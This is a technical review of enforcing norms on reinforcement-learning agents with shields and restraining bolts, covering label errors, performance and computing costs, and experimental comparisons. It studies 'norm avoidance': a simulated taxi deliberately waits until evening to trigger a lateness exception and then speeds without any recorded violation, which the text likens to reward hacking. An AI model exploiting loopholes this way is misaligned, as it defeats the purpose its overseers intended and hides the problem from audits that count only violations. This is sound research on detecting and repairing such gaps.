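In most experiments with shields and bolts, a simulator supplies the labels without error, so the experiments don't test whether labels are reliable. Outside a simulator, even a small error rate adds up. If a labelling function is right on 99% of steps, independently each time, the chance of a 1,000-step day without an error is about 0.004%. With 99.99% accuracy, the chance is about 90%. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent checks without a mistake.

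Checks of the enforcer's sensors should use events from the trained agent's own operation. A sensor may be almost perfect at detecting gates that people close and still fail when a robot has learned to bump the post. Testers should also cause faults deliberately, such as disconnecting the gate sensor, to see whether the robot stops or drives off.

The useful evidence for a shield that rules out violations altogether is a long record of operation, in varied conditions, with no observation that contradicts the abstraction. A single rise of 3 litres in one second would refute the water tank's model. For a probabilistic shield, testers need to compare predicted and actual risks. If violations follow 6% of the actions that the shield rated at 2% risk, either the model is wrong or the agent's later choices were riskier than the calculation assumed. To find out which, testers would have to let the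 agent take some of those actions and then make it follow the safest policy. They can do this safely in a simulator, but on a real farm some of the test runs would end in the ditch.

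## What enforcement costs in task performance and computation

Even with perfect sensors and a correct model, an enforcer comes at a price. Suppose the farm robot could earn 100 points a day if it ignored every norm. The best compliant policy earns 85, the best policy that its shield permits earns 80, and the policy it has actually learned earns 76. The loss of 24 points is then the sum of three differences:

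100 − 76 = (100 − 85) + (85 − 80) + (80 − 76)

The agent loses 15 points by following the norm, 5 because the shield is cautious and blocks some harmless actions, and 4 because its learning is imperfect. An enforcer can make that learning better or worse. Most experiments report only the final score, which combines all three losses. Enforcement also takes computation, which is measured in hours and milliseconds rather than points.

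### The price of the norm

A norm restricts an agent to a subset of its policies, and the best policy in that subset cannot perform better than the best policy overall. The gap in performance between the two is the same for every enforcer that secures full compliance. This gap accounts for most of the points that Pac-Man agents lost under the ban on eating ghosts, and a better enforcer could not have recovered those points.

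*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much enforcement reduces reward in one task. An agent crosses a simulated city to reach a goal worth 1 point. It must keep out of a military zone and, during school hours, away from pedestrians. The goal is at least 40 moves from the start. With a discount factor of 0.995, arriving on the 40th move is worth 0.995³⁹, or 0.82. Agents that learned to reach the goal within the rules averaged about 0.61, the value of arriving after about 100 moves. The rules therefore reduced the average reward by at most 0.21 points, and by less if the streets make the shortest route longer than 40 moves.

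The experiment doesn't measure how much enforcement reduces task performance, because a violation ends the run without any reward. No agent could reach the goal by the forbidden route, so even the agents without a safety mechanism had to learn the detour.

### The price of caution

A shield with a coarse model blocks some harmless actions. In the water tank example without the three-second rule, the level only has to stay between 1 and 99 litres. In one second, it can rise by up to 2 litres with the valve open and fall by up to 1 litre with the valve closed. A shield that registers only which band the level is in has to treat all levels in that band alike.

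With ten bands of 10 litres, the shield must avoid the lowest band because part of it is below 1 litre. It must also keep the valve open whenever the tank holds between 10 and 20 litres, since a tank at 10 litres could otherwise drop into the lowest band. This precaution is unnecessary at 19 litres, but the shield treats all levels within a band the same.

| Number of bands | Valve may be closed | Valve may be open | Agent has a choice |
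|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | from 2 litres up | below 97 litres | from 2 to 97 litres |
| 10 | from 20 litres up | below 80 litres | from 20 to 80 litres |
| 4 | from 50 litres up | below 50 litres | nowhere |
| 3 | never | never | no shield exists |

The norm is the same in every row. If the water is cheapest to heat at about 15 litres, an agent can discover this with 100 bands but not with ten. With four bands, the agent has nothing to learn because the shield makes every decision.

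The same thing happened in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, which divides continuous quantities such as speed and distance into cells. On the coarsest grids for a cruise control, an oil pump and a voltage converter, the program usually classified the starting state itself as unsafe, so it produced no usable shield. Finer grids solved the problem but took longer to compute. In a task where the agent keeps a ball bouncing, halving the width of the cells raised their number from 900,000 to 3.6 million and the computing time from about 2 minutes to 19. These shields rely on sampled simulations, which provide statistical evidence of safety rather than a proof. A method that proves safety took 41 hours on the finer grid and could not find a shield on the coarser one.

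With an exact model, a shield can enforce a limit without reducing performance more than the limit itself requires. *ProSh* (2025) studies agents that must keep their expected total cost below a limit, and adds the remaining risk allowance to the agent's state. In deterministic environments, the best policy under its shield performs as well as the best policy that respects the limit.

A bolt's fines can also make an agent too cautious, as with the self-driving car that never leaves the garage, even though a bolt has no model and blocks no actions. If the fines are too small, the agent earns more by breaking the norm than the best compliant policy does, which makes the second difference in the sum negative. A high score under a bolt therefore can't be interpreted without a count of violations.

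### What blocked actions do to learning

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of correcting an agent. Masking works like a preemptive shield, replacement works like a post-posed one, and projection picks the safe action closest to the agent's choice. The researchers tested each method on balancing a pendulum and on holding a simulated quadrotor steady despite disturbances. They ran each combination of method and task ten times with each of five learning algorithms.

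All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still committed some after their learning had levelled off. The protected agents earned more reward early in training and converged about as fast as the unprotected agents, or faster. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller. Small numerical errors can leave projection without a solution. It also picks actions at the edge of the safe set, which often leaves the agent little room at the next step.

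How the agent learned from corrections mattered as much as the method of correction. Agents given a constant penalty for each correction earned the highest reward, needed the fewest interventions, and outscored the average unprotected agent. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world, however, agents with such a penalty settled on worse paths. Following the advice to learn from the action actually carried out helped with projection but hurt with replacement, so no single approach yet works for every task.

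The benchmark favours enforcement, because a quadrotor that stays near its target position is both doing its task and staying safe, so the norm barely reduces its task performance. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that research on provably safe learning has tested few kinds of rule, and give waiting at a red light as an example of what real traffic requires.

A shield can slow learning when the norm conflicts with the obvious route. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shortest way to the goal crosses lava, and the agent has to find a bridge or go around. Shielded agents took longer to converge there than unshielded ones, though never more than 100,000 steps. They were safe throughout training and did better than agents trained with two standard methods that learn to respect a limit on violations. Those agents learned to respect the limit, but neither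 method found a good policy in every environment.

### Taking the shield away

The shield-trained agents in Könighofer and colleagues' *Snake* experiments collided more often once the shield was off. Switching a shield off all at once leaves the agent too reliant on it, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), which proposes phasing it out gradually. The probability that the shield applies falls during training, and the agent receives a negative reward whenever it takes an action the shield would have blocked. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also suggests removing the shield gradually as the agent's own policy becomes safe.

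Fading the shield lets some violations through. If the robot chooses a forbidden action ten times a day and the probability p that the shield blocks it has fallen to 0.9, the robot commits about one violation a day. This is acceptable in a simulator but defeats the shield's purpose on a real farm. After fading, compliance with the norm again depends on the learned policy, so the shield no longer guarantees it.

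Adding a shield only after training avoids this dependence but lowers performance. In the cruise control task, where lower cost is better, agents trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for agents given it afterwards. When added afterwards, the shield intervened 13.5 times per run. Choosing the lowest-cost safe replacement each time reduced the cost by only 5%, so most of the loss came from the learned strategy rather than poor replacements.

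A bolted agent also depends on its bolt after training. It no longer needs the rewards, but it still needs the automaton's state. If the farmer removes the bolt, the robot at the exit has no information about whether it has closed the gate.

### Shields and penalties on the same task

Ascari and colleagues compare a shield with a plain penalty in the most detail. Their agent chooses among stretches of road, such as "drive north to the next intersection", instead of single moves. The shield learns to estimate the probability that a whole stretch will be safe, which is the expected product of the probabilities that each move is safe. A stretch of ten moves that are each 98% safe is about 82% safe.

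The shield then multiplies the agent's preference for each stretch by this estimate and rescales the results. Suppose the agent would take a short street with probability 0.8 and a detour with probability 0.2, and the estimates are 10% and 100%. The new probability of the short street is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The shield needs no model of the environment. It makes a dangerous choice less likely but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid one.

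The experiment used six penalties on two maps. On the smaller one, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it may fail to stop in time. The table gives the average return and the total number of violations at the end of training.

| Penalty per violation | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Small map: return | Small map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
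| 0.1 | 0 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 144 | 0.69 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 147 | 0.68 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 139 | 0.70 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 147 | 0.70 | 94 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 145 | 0.68 | 99 |

On the small map, making the penalty ten times as large reduced violations by only 12%. A shield that learned its estimates while the agent trained had 79% fewer violations than the best penalty, with a similar return. A shield that learned its estimates beforehand had 99% fewer, but this count presumably excludes any violations while it was collecting data.

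On the large map, no penalized agent learned to reach the goal, although agents without any penalty did. The penalized agents probably learned to stay put because they were penalized for violations immediately but received no reward until they first reached the goal by chance. The norm still allowed a good route, so the failure was in learning. But an older shield that checks only the next move also failed on this map, so the result doesn't show that shields in general are better. Ascari and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian method, in which the training algorithm adjusts the penalty itself. It solved the large map, but with about six times as many violations as the shield that learned during training.

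Three other tests point the same way:

- Agents in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* received penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for violations in five tasks. Larger penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety, and the agents with the best task performance were those with small penalties that broke the rules.
- In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that lost 1 point for slipping into lava reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training. Shielded agents slipped only a few times and earned a high reward early on.
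- The unshielded agents in Brorholt and colleagues' *crossroads* and *gravity* environments, which ended up far less safe than those with a 100-step shield, had also trained with a penalty.

These results are evidence against penalties that designers pick by hand. They are less informative about normative bolts, which compute or search for the size of the fine and give the agent the automaton's state. Nearly all the rules concern single states, such as lava or a collision, so they do not test how well either method handles a norm about the order of events.

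### Computation before the agent acts

A formula can need a very large automaton. Suppose the farmer wants the robot to check the fence at the tenth step from the end of its working day. Because the day could end at any step, the automaton has to record whether the robot checked the fence at each of the last ten steps, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. For the twentieth step from the end, it takes over a million, although the formula is only a little longer. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is more than 4 billion at n = 5.

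Shields and bolts both face this limit, but the norms in most experiments are far below it. The gate norm needs three states and the party norm needs 17. The problem is usually that each added norm multiplies the number of states, both in the game solved to build a shield and in the table a bolted agent has to fill. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that shields built from temporal logic in this way suit only small environments with discrete states.

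To speed up shield computation, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a problem into connected parts that computers can work on in parallel. Storage is also a problem because a shield must record the allowed actions for every cell of the state space. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) compresses this record into a decision tree, which works because neighbouring cells often allow the same actions.

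### Calling the shield only where the agent might err

At runtime, a shield for a small environment only has to look up an entry in a table. Shields that calculate as they go take longer. The slowest shield that Heck and colleagues timed averaged less than 4 milliseconds per decision on episodes of 200 steps. A shield can need much more computation when inputs are continuous and it has to check many formulas.

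Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much computing time a shield adds, using 1,000 formulas. In *Particle World*, an agent moves across a plane to a target without hitting obstacles. Running a shield at every step made an episode take 31 to 40 times as much computing time, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

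The agents could not simply do without the shield. The five best, chosen from more than 250, had no collisions in 100 trials each. But when the researchers analysed the agents' neural networks, they found inputs for which each of the five would hit something. Their method finds out where the agent is reliable and turns the shield off there:

1. A program divides the possible inputs into regions and samples each one to estimate whether the agent always acts safely in it.
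2. For each region that looks safe, a second program tries to prove that the network picks a safe action for every input in the region. If it finds a counterexample, it reclassifies the region as unsafe.
3. A third program merges neighbouring unsafe regions. *Particle World* had about 60,000 of them, and searching through so many at every step would use up much of the time saved. Merging may absorb some safe regions, which leads to unnecessary checks but no violations.
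4. While the agent runs, the shield is on only in the unsafe regions.

In the other task, *Mapless Navigation*, a robot crosses an unknown arena using only its own sensors. Overhead is the computing time for an episode divided by the time without a shield. The ranges cover five agents per task.

| Task | Overhead with the shield always on | Steps with the guided shield on | Overhead with the guided shield |
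|---|---|---|---|
| *Particle World* | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| *Mapless Navigation* | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

For one navigation agent, the shield was on for 1.3% of steps, but the episode took 1.6 times as long. Calling a shield with a 4.5-fold overhead that rarely should add only about 5%, so most of the other added time presumably goes into checking which region the agent is in. Whether these figures matter depends on the task. If a decision takes 0.1 milliseconds, a 40-fold overhead makes it 4 milliseconds, which is negligible for a valve that moves once a second but too slow for a controller that must respond within a millisecond.

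The method requires less computation while the agent runs but more beforehand. Proving the regions safe took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors. Corsi and colleagues skipped this step for *Mapless Navigation*, so the lower figures there come with only a probabilistic assurance that the unshielded regions are safe. The proof also applies to only one network, so it has to be repeated if the agent keeps learning, whereas an ordinary shield stays valid however the agent changes.

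### Who pays, and when

| Stage | Shield | Restraining bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | building the abstraction and solving the game, in seconds to hours | writing the formulas and setting the rewards or fines; computing fines took 2.5 hours on the merchant's small map |
| During training | a check at every step | violations until the agent has learned the norm; more states to learn about |
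| At run time | a check at every step | updating the automata |
| When a norm changes | a new shield, and lower performance until the agent retrains | new fines and retraining, with violations in the meantime |

The bolt's violations during training matter only if they harm somebody. In a simulator, they only use computing time. The bolt also doesn't require anyone to build an abstraction, but this saves less work when there is a simulator, because a simulator is already a model, and *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* derives its shields from simulated runs. Not needing a model saves the most work when the agent has to learn in the real world, where its violations also do the most damage.

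Searching for fines can take more computation than calculating a shield. For each set of *Pac-Man* norms, the search took 500 complete training runs. A shield that learns its estimates takes less computation than this search, but it still slows training. In Ascari and colleagues' tests, training with one took longer than training with a penalty, by 64% on the large map and 78% on the small one.

None of these experiments measures how changing a norm affects task performance or computation. The cruise control experiment offers a rough guide for shields, because an agent first shielded after training resembles one that has just been given a new rule. The agent shielded only after training had a cost 65% higher than one trained under the shield. The ordered version of the bolt can switch off an old norm without retraining, but there is no comparable figure for adding a new one.

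The experiments also don't directly compare a shield with a normative bolt that uses computed fines. The closest is Varricchione and colleagues' comparison of an action mask with the original bolt. The merchant's game would suit a direct comparison because it is small enough to compute the best policy with and without the norms. Researchers could then measure separately how much performance is lost to the norms, to caution and to imperfect learning. Adding a norm halfway through would show how many violations occur, and how many hours of retraining are needed, before each enforcer adapts.

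## Obeying a norm's wording while defeating its purpose

An agent can commit no violations and still defeat a norm's purpose. Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and gives an example from the COVID-19 lockdowns, when some people adopted dogs partly because the rules let dog owners go outside. They broke no rule, but the rules were supposed to keep people at home. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) had already described the problem and compared several remedies.

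Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a reward that only approximates what its designer wants. An agent that avoids a norm instead exploits a gap in the norm, often an exception that it can trigger itself, and it may still do its task very well.

### The taxi that waits for the evening

Alcaraz found the problem while testing a simulated taxi. The taxi moves on a 10 × 10 grid, picks up a passenger and drives to a building, choosing at each step whether to go slowly or fast. A norm forbids speeding unless the taxi is late. The taxi counts as late whenever it has a passenger in the evening, which begins at step 15.

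In one version of the game, the taxi gets 45 points for picking up a passenger at a parking spot and 100 for the delivery. With a passenger on board, each slow step costs 1 point and each fast step 0.5. Time without a passenger costs nothing. After training, the taxi behaved as follows:

1. It did not hurry to the passenger, since no norm set a time for the pick-up.
2. It waited until evening and then picked up the passenger. It now counted as late, so the speed limit no longer applied.
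3. It drove fast to the building.

The taxi scored 140.5 points, the highest possible score, without violating the norm. That score fits a trip of nine fast steps, since 45 + 100 − 9 × 0.5 = 140.5. Nine slow steps would have given 136, so the taxi gained 4.5 points by waiting for the exception.

### Norms from an argument among stakeholders

The taxi's norms come from a system in which several stakeholders argue about when a norm applies. Each stakeholder has an avatar, a set of rules that turns facts about the situation into arguments. For example, the taxi company's avatar argues against the ban on stopping in the road because the vehicle is a taxi, which defeats the ban. The police avatar replies that there is a parking spot nearby, which defeats the company's argument and restores the ban. A program accepts every unattacked argument, rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks,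 and repeats the process with the rest. If the ban survives and the taxi has stopped in the road, the program records a violation.

Alcaraz specified the taxi's arguments himself, but his thesis also includes an algorithm, ARIA, that extracts exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour. Someone first has to identify the norm by another method. ARIA then looks for the circumstances in which people do not follow it and arranges them as a graph of arguments and counterarguments.

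Like one version of Neufeld's supervised agent, the taxi has a separate Q-table for violations and uses reward only to break ties. This gives norms the strict priority over reward that Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz asked for, but the taxi still evaded the norm.

### Detecting an exception that the agent made for itself

To detect avoidance, Alcaraz separates non-compliance from violation. Driving fast in the evening does not comply with the speed limit, but the exception prevents it from counting as a violation. Let C be −1 if the agent fails to comply and 0 otherwise, and let D be −1 if an exception applies and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is then

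V = min(0, C − D)

which is −1 only when the agent fails to comply and has no exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely.

Under the thesis's definition, an exception excuses non-compliance if either of two conditions holds. The first is that something outside the agent triggered the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. The second is that the agent triggered the exception on a compliant path to another goal that it could not have reached otherwise. As printed, the definition counts non-compliance as avoidance when at least one of these conditions fails. That cannot be the intended meaning, because it would count behaviour that the thesis marks as correct as avoidance. The test cases make sense only if avoidance requires both conditions to fail.

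Alcaraz compared three agents with a policy that only maximises reward. All three put violations first:

- *Lex* then minimises non-compliance under exceptions it triggered itself, and uses reward to break ties.
- *Lex-C* adds two criteria before reward, which are to reach as many goals as possible and to comply as far as possible on the way.
- *Lex-O* works like Lex-C but excuses exceptions that the agent triggered while pursuing another goal.

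| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked; there is no detour | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with a detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| A device may buy energy from the national grid only if it took less than it needed from a shared pool | take what it needs and buy nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
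| The same, but taking less lets it share energy with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed if it is behind schedule | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but waiting lets it serve a crowded stop | wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

The six test environments, which do not include the taxi, are tiny and deterministic, and Alcaraz built them from the same conditions as his definition. The results therefore show that Lex-O implements the definition, but not that it would catch a loophole nobody had thought of. The reward-only policy ignores norms, so comparing Lex-O with it does not show how often an ordinary norm-following agent would have avoided the loopholes.

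Some forms of avoidance fall outside the definition. The Pac-Man agents that kept their score below 100 prevented the deadline for eating a ghost from ever arriving, without relying on an exception. Two agents could also trigger exceptions for each other, but Alcaraz leaves this case to future work. He offers no formal guarantee and writes that no current method ensures that agents won't avoid norms.

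Lex-C and Lex-O can also be too strict, because they treat every permission as a last resort. An ambulance that is allowed to exceed the speed limit would obey the limit whenever it could reach the hospital without speeding, unless its designer made arriving in time part of the goal.

### The same loophole under a shield and a bolt

A shield that enforces the taxi's speed limit with the same exception blocks the fast action unless the taxi is late, but it does not block waiting, because waiting never makes a violation unavoidable. The taxi takes the best course of action that the shield permits, even if the people who wrote the norm would have rejected it. Under a normative bolt, the taxi can also set off at once, drive fast and accept a fine at each step.

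If waiting costs w points in total and the fine is f points per step, the taxi's options are worth, without discounting:

- wait, then drive fast: 140.5 − w
- set off at once and drive slowly: 136
- set off at once and drive fast (bolt only): 140.5 − 9f

| Cost of waiting | Fine per step | Best policy under the shield | Best policy under the bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | wait, then drive fast | drive fast at once and pay 1.8 |
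| 3 | 1 | wait, then drive fast | wait, then drive fast |
| 6 | 0.2 | drive slowly at once | drive fast at once and pay 1.8 |
| 6 | 1 | drive slowly at once | drive slowly at once |

When waiting loses the taxi 3 points, raising the fine from 0.2 to 1 makes it wait instead of violating the norm. Violations fall from nine per trip to none, so a designer who counted only violations would wrongly conclude that the larger fine had worked. No fine can make the taxi set off at once and drive slowly as long as waiting loses it less than 4.5 points. Computing the fines exactly does not help either, because the taxi that waits already has the lowest possible number of violations.

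An agent can gain by bringing about the situation in which a normative bolt gives a refund for an exception, although it cannot gain from the refund itself.

### Reading and repairing the norm

Defenders of explicit norms can reply that people can find and close this loophole. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, whereas an agent with implicit norms cannot give a genuine explanation. Neufeld and colleagues also cite transparency and auditability as reasons to state norms formally. An auditor of the taxi could see that the speed limit was suspended at every fast step because of the rule "evening and passenger means late". Alcaraz removes the avatars after training to protect stakeholders' private information, but investigators could reconnect them after an accident to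 work out which norms applied.

An auditor who checks only for violations will find none, so the audit also has to cover how often exceptions apply. If taxis that set off at once are late on 10% of trips, and the trained taxi is late on 95%, the auditor should look at what the trained taxi does before it becomes late.

The authority can then amend the norm. For example, it can cancel the exception if the taxi has stood idle while a passenger was waiting:

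late ∧ ¬(true S idle)

The part in brackets is true if the taxi has been idle at any step so far. One extra bit of memory is enough to track this, so a shield or a bolt can enforce the amended norm as easily as the old one. But the taxi could now drive in circles instead of standing still. The authority could then add the purpose itself as a norm, such as "pick up the passenger within ten steps of the call", but a taxi stuck in traffic would be unable to avoid breaking it.

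Amendments also take time to reach the agent. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) notes that the original normative bolts require retraining when a norm changes. The ordered version was designed to reduce this problem. In Alcaraz's system, a program sometimes forced the speed limit to apply during training, whatever the avatars had concluded, and the taxi learned to obey this signal. An operator who discovered the loophole could use the signal at once as an emergency measure, but this would also remove the exception for taxis that were late for good reason.

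Defenders can add that learned rewards have loopholes too. In Varricchione and colleagues' experiment, a boat given a hand-written reward for passing checkpoints learned to go back and forth over one of them, and a reward inferred from data can contain similar mistakes. Alcaraz expects agents that learn from demonstrations to be free of avoidance if the demonstrations are. This is plausible for an agent that copies what it sees, but less so for one that infers a reward and maximises it. If every driver in the demonstrations sets off immediately, the data contain no example of waiting, and the inferred reward may not penalise waiting.

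Critics answer that separating the norm from the reward only moves the problem of stating values into the specification. The exception for late taxis was presumably meant for delays that nobody chose, but the formula omitted that condition. More careful drafting will not catch every such gap. Alcaraz points out that conceptual flaws such as integer overflow have often gone unnoticed in computer science. Arnold and Scheutz argue more broadly that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm.

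The critics are right that the problem has only moved to the written norm, and the taxi example shows that strict enforcement can make matters worse by leaving avoidance as the only profitable option. But a faulty line in a written norm is easier to find and correct than a faulty value in a neural network. This advantage is greatest when the first few cases of avoidance do little harm, because people will often discover the gap only after an agent has used it.

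### Who writes the specification, and who answers for its gaps

The independent authority behind a restraining bolt could be a legislature, which has public rules and a procedure for changing them. But legislators write for people, so somebody has to decide which sensor readings count as "late". If the designer decides, the choice may favour the designer's own product.

Letting stakeholders argue spreads the decision among several parties, but it does not make the parties impartial. In the taxi's case, the argument that evening trips are late came from the taxi company, which benefits from faster trips. The police avatar's only reply was that no exceptions apply in cities, which evidently did not stop the taxi. Alcaraz also observes that stakeholders may withhold arguments if others can inspect their avatars.

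Specifications extracted from behaviour have different weaknesses. If many drivers in the data speed in the evening, an algorithm like ARIA could wrongly treat evening speeding as an accepted exception. The data may also come from groups that disagree about the norm. Alcaraz cites evidence that people hold humans and artificial agents to different moral standards. If so, even a perfect record of human behaviour could yield the wrong norm for a machine.

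Whoever writes a specification also has to maintain it. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, argue that norms gradually stop matching the values of the people they govern as people join and leave, so someone has to keep revising the norms. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a procedure that sanctions some disobedient agents but also logs their disobedience as a sign that the norm may need reform. The evening taxi would never appear in that log because it never disobeys. To catch it, the procedure would also have to record unusual use of exceptions.

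Responsibility for a gap is hard to assign because the gap may depend on more than the norm. In another version of the taxi game, the taxi loses a point for every step without a passenger, so waiting longer than four steps for the exception would not be worthwhile. The speed limit and its exception are the same in both versions. Whoever designed the reward so that waiting lost no points therefore gave the taxi a reason to use the loophole, perhaps without reading the norm. Whoever wrote the norm could not have predicted the result without seeing the reward. A sensible division of duties would make the authority responsible for the wording, and the agent's developer responsible for testing each new reward against it and reporting any exception that becomes more frequent after training.

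### Offering one loophole to three agents

The taxi game could test whether externally imposed norms are easier to evade than learned rewards. Researchers would train three groups of taxis with the same observations and points for deliveries. One group would also receive a reward inferred from demonstrations, another a normative bolt with computed fines, and the third a shield. The demonstrators would set off at once and speed only when random traffic had delayed them. The bolt and the shield would use the flawed definition of "late".

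The researchers would repeat the training with waiting penalties of 0, 3 and 6 points. They would count violations and the trips on which a taxi became late without a traffic delay. They would also check whether taxis delayed by traffic still used the exception, since an agent that never speeds has lost a permission it was supposed to have.

If the taxis with a bolt or a shield waited for the evening and those with a learned reward did not, the demonstrations would have conveyed part of the purpose that the formula left out. If all three groups waited, avoidance would be a general problem of maximising reward, not one specific to outside norms. The researchers would then try to repair each system by amending the formula for the bolt and the shield and adding demonstrations for the learned reward. To test the claim that explicit norms are easier to correct, they would count the rounds of repair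 and hours of retraining needed before the taxis stopped making themselves late.
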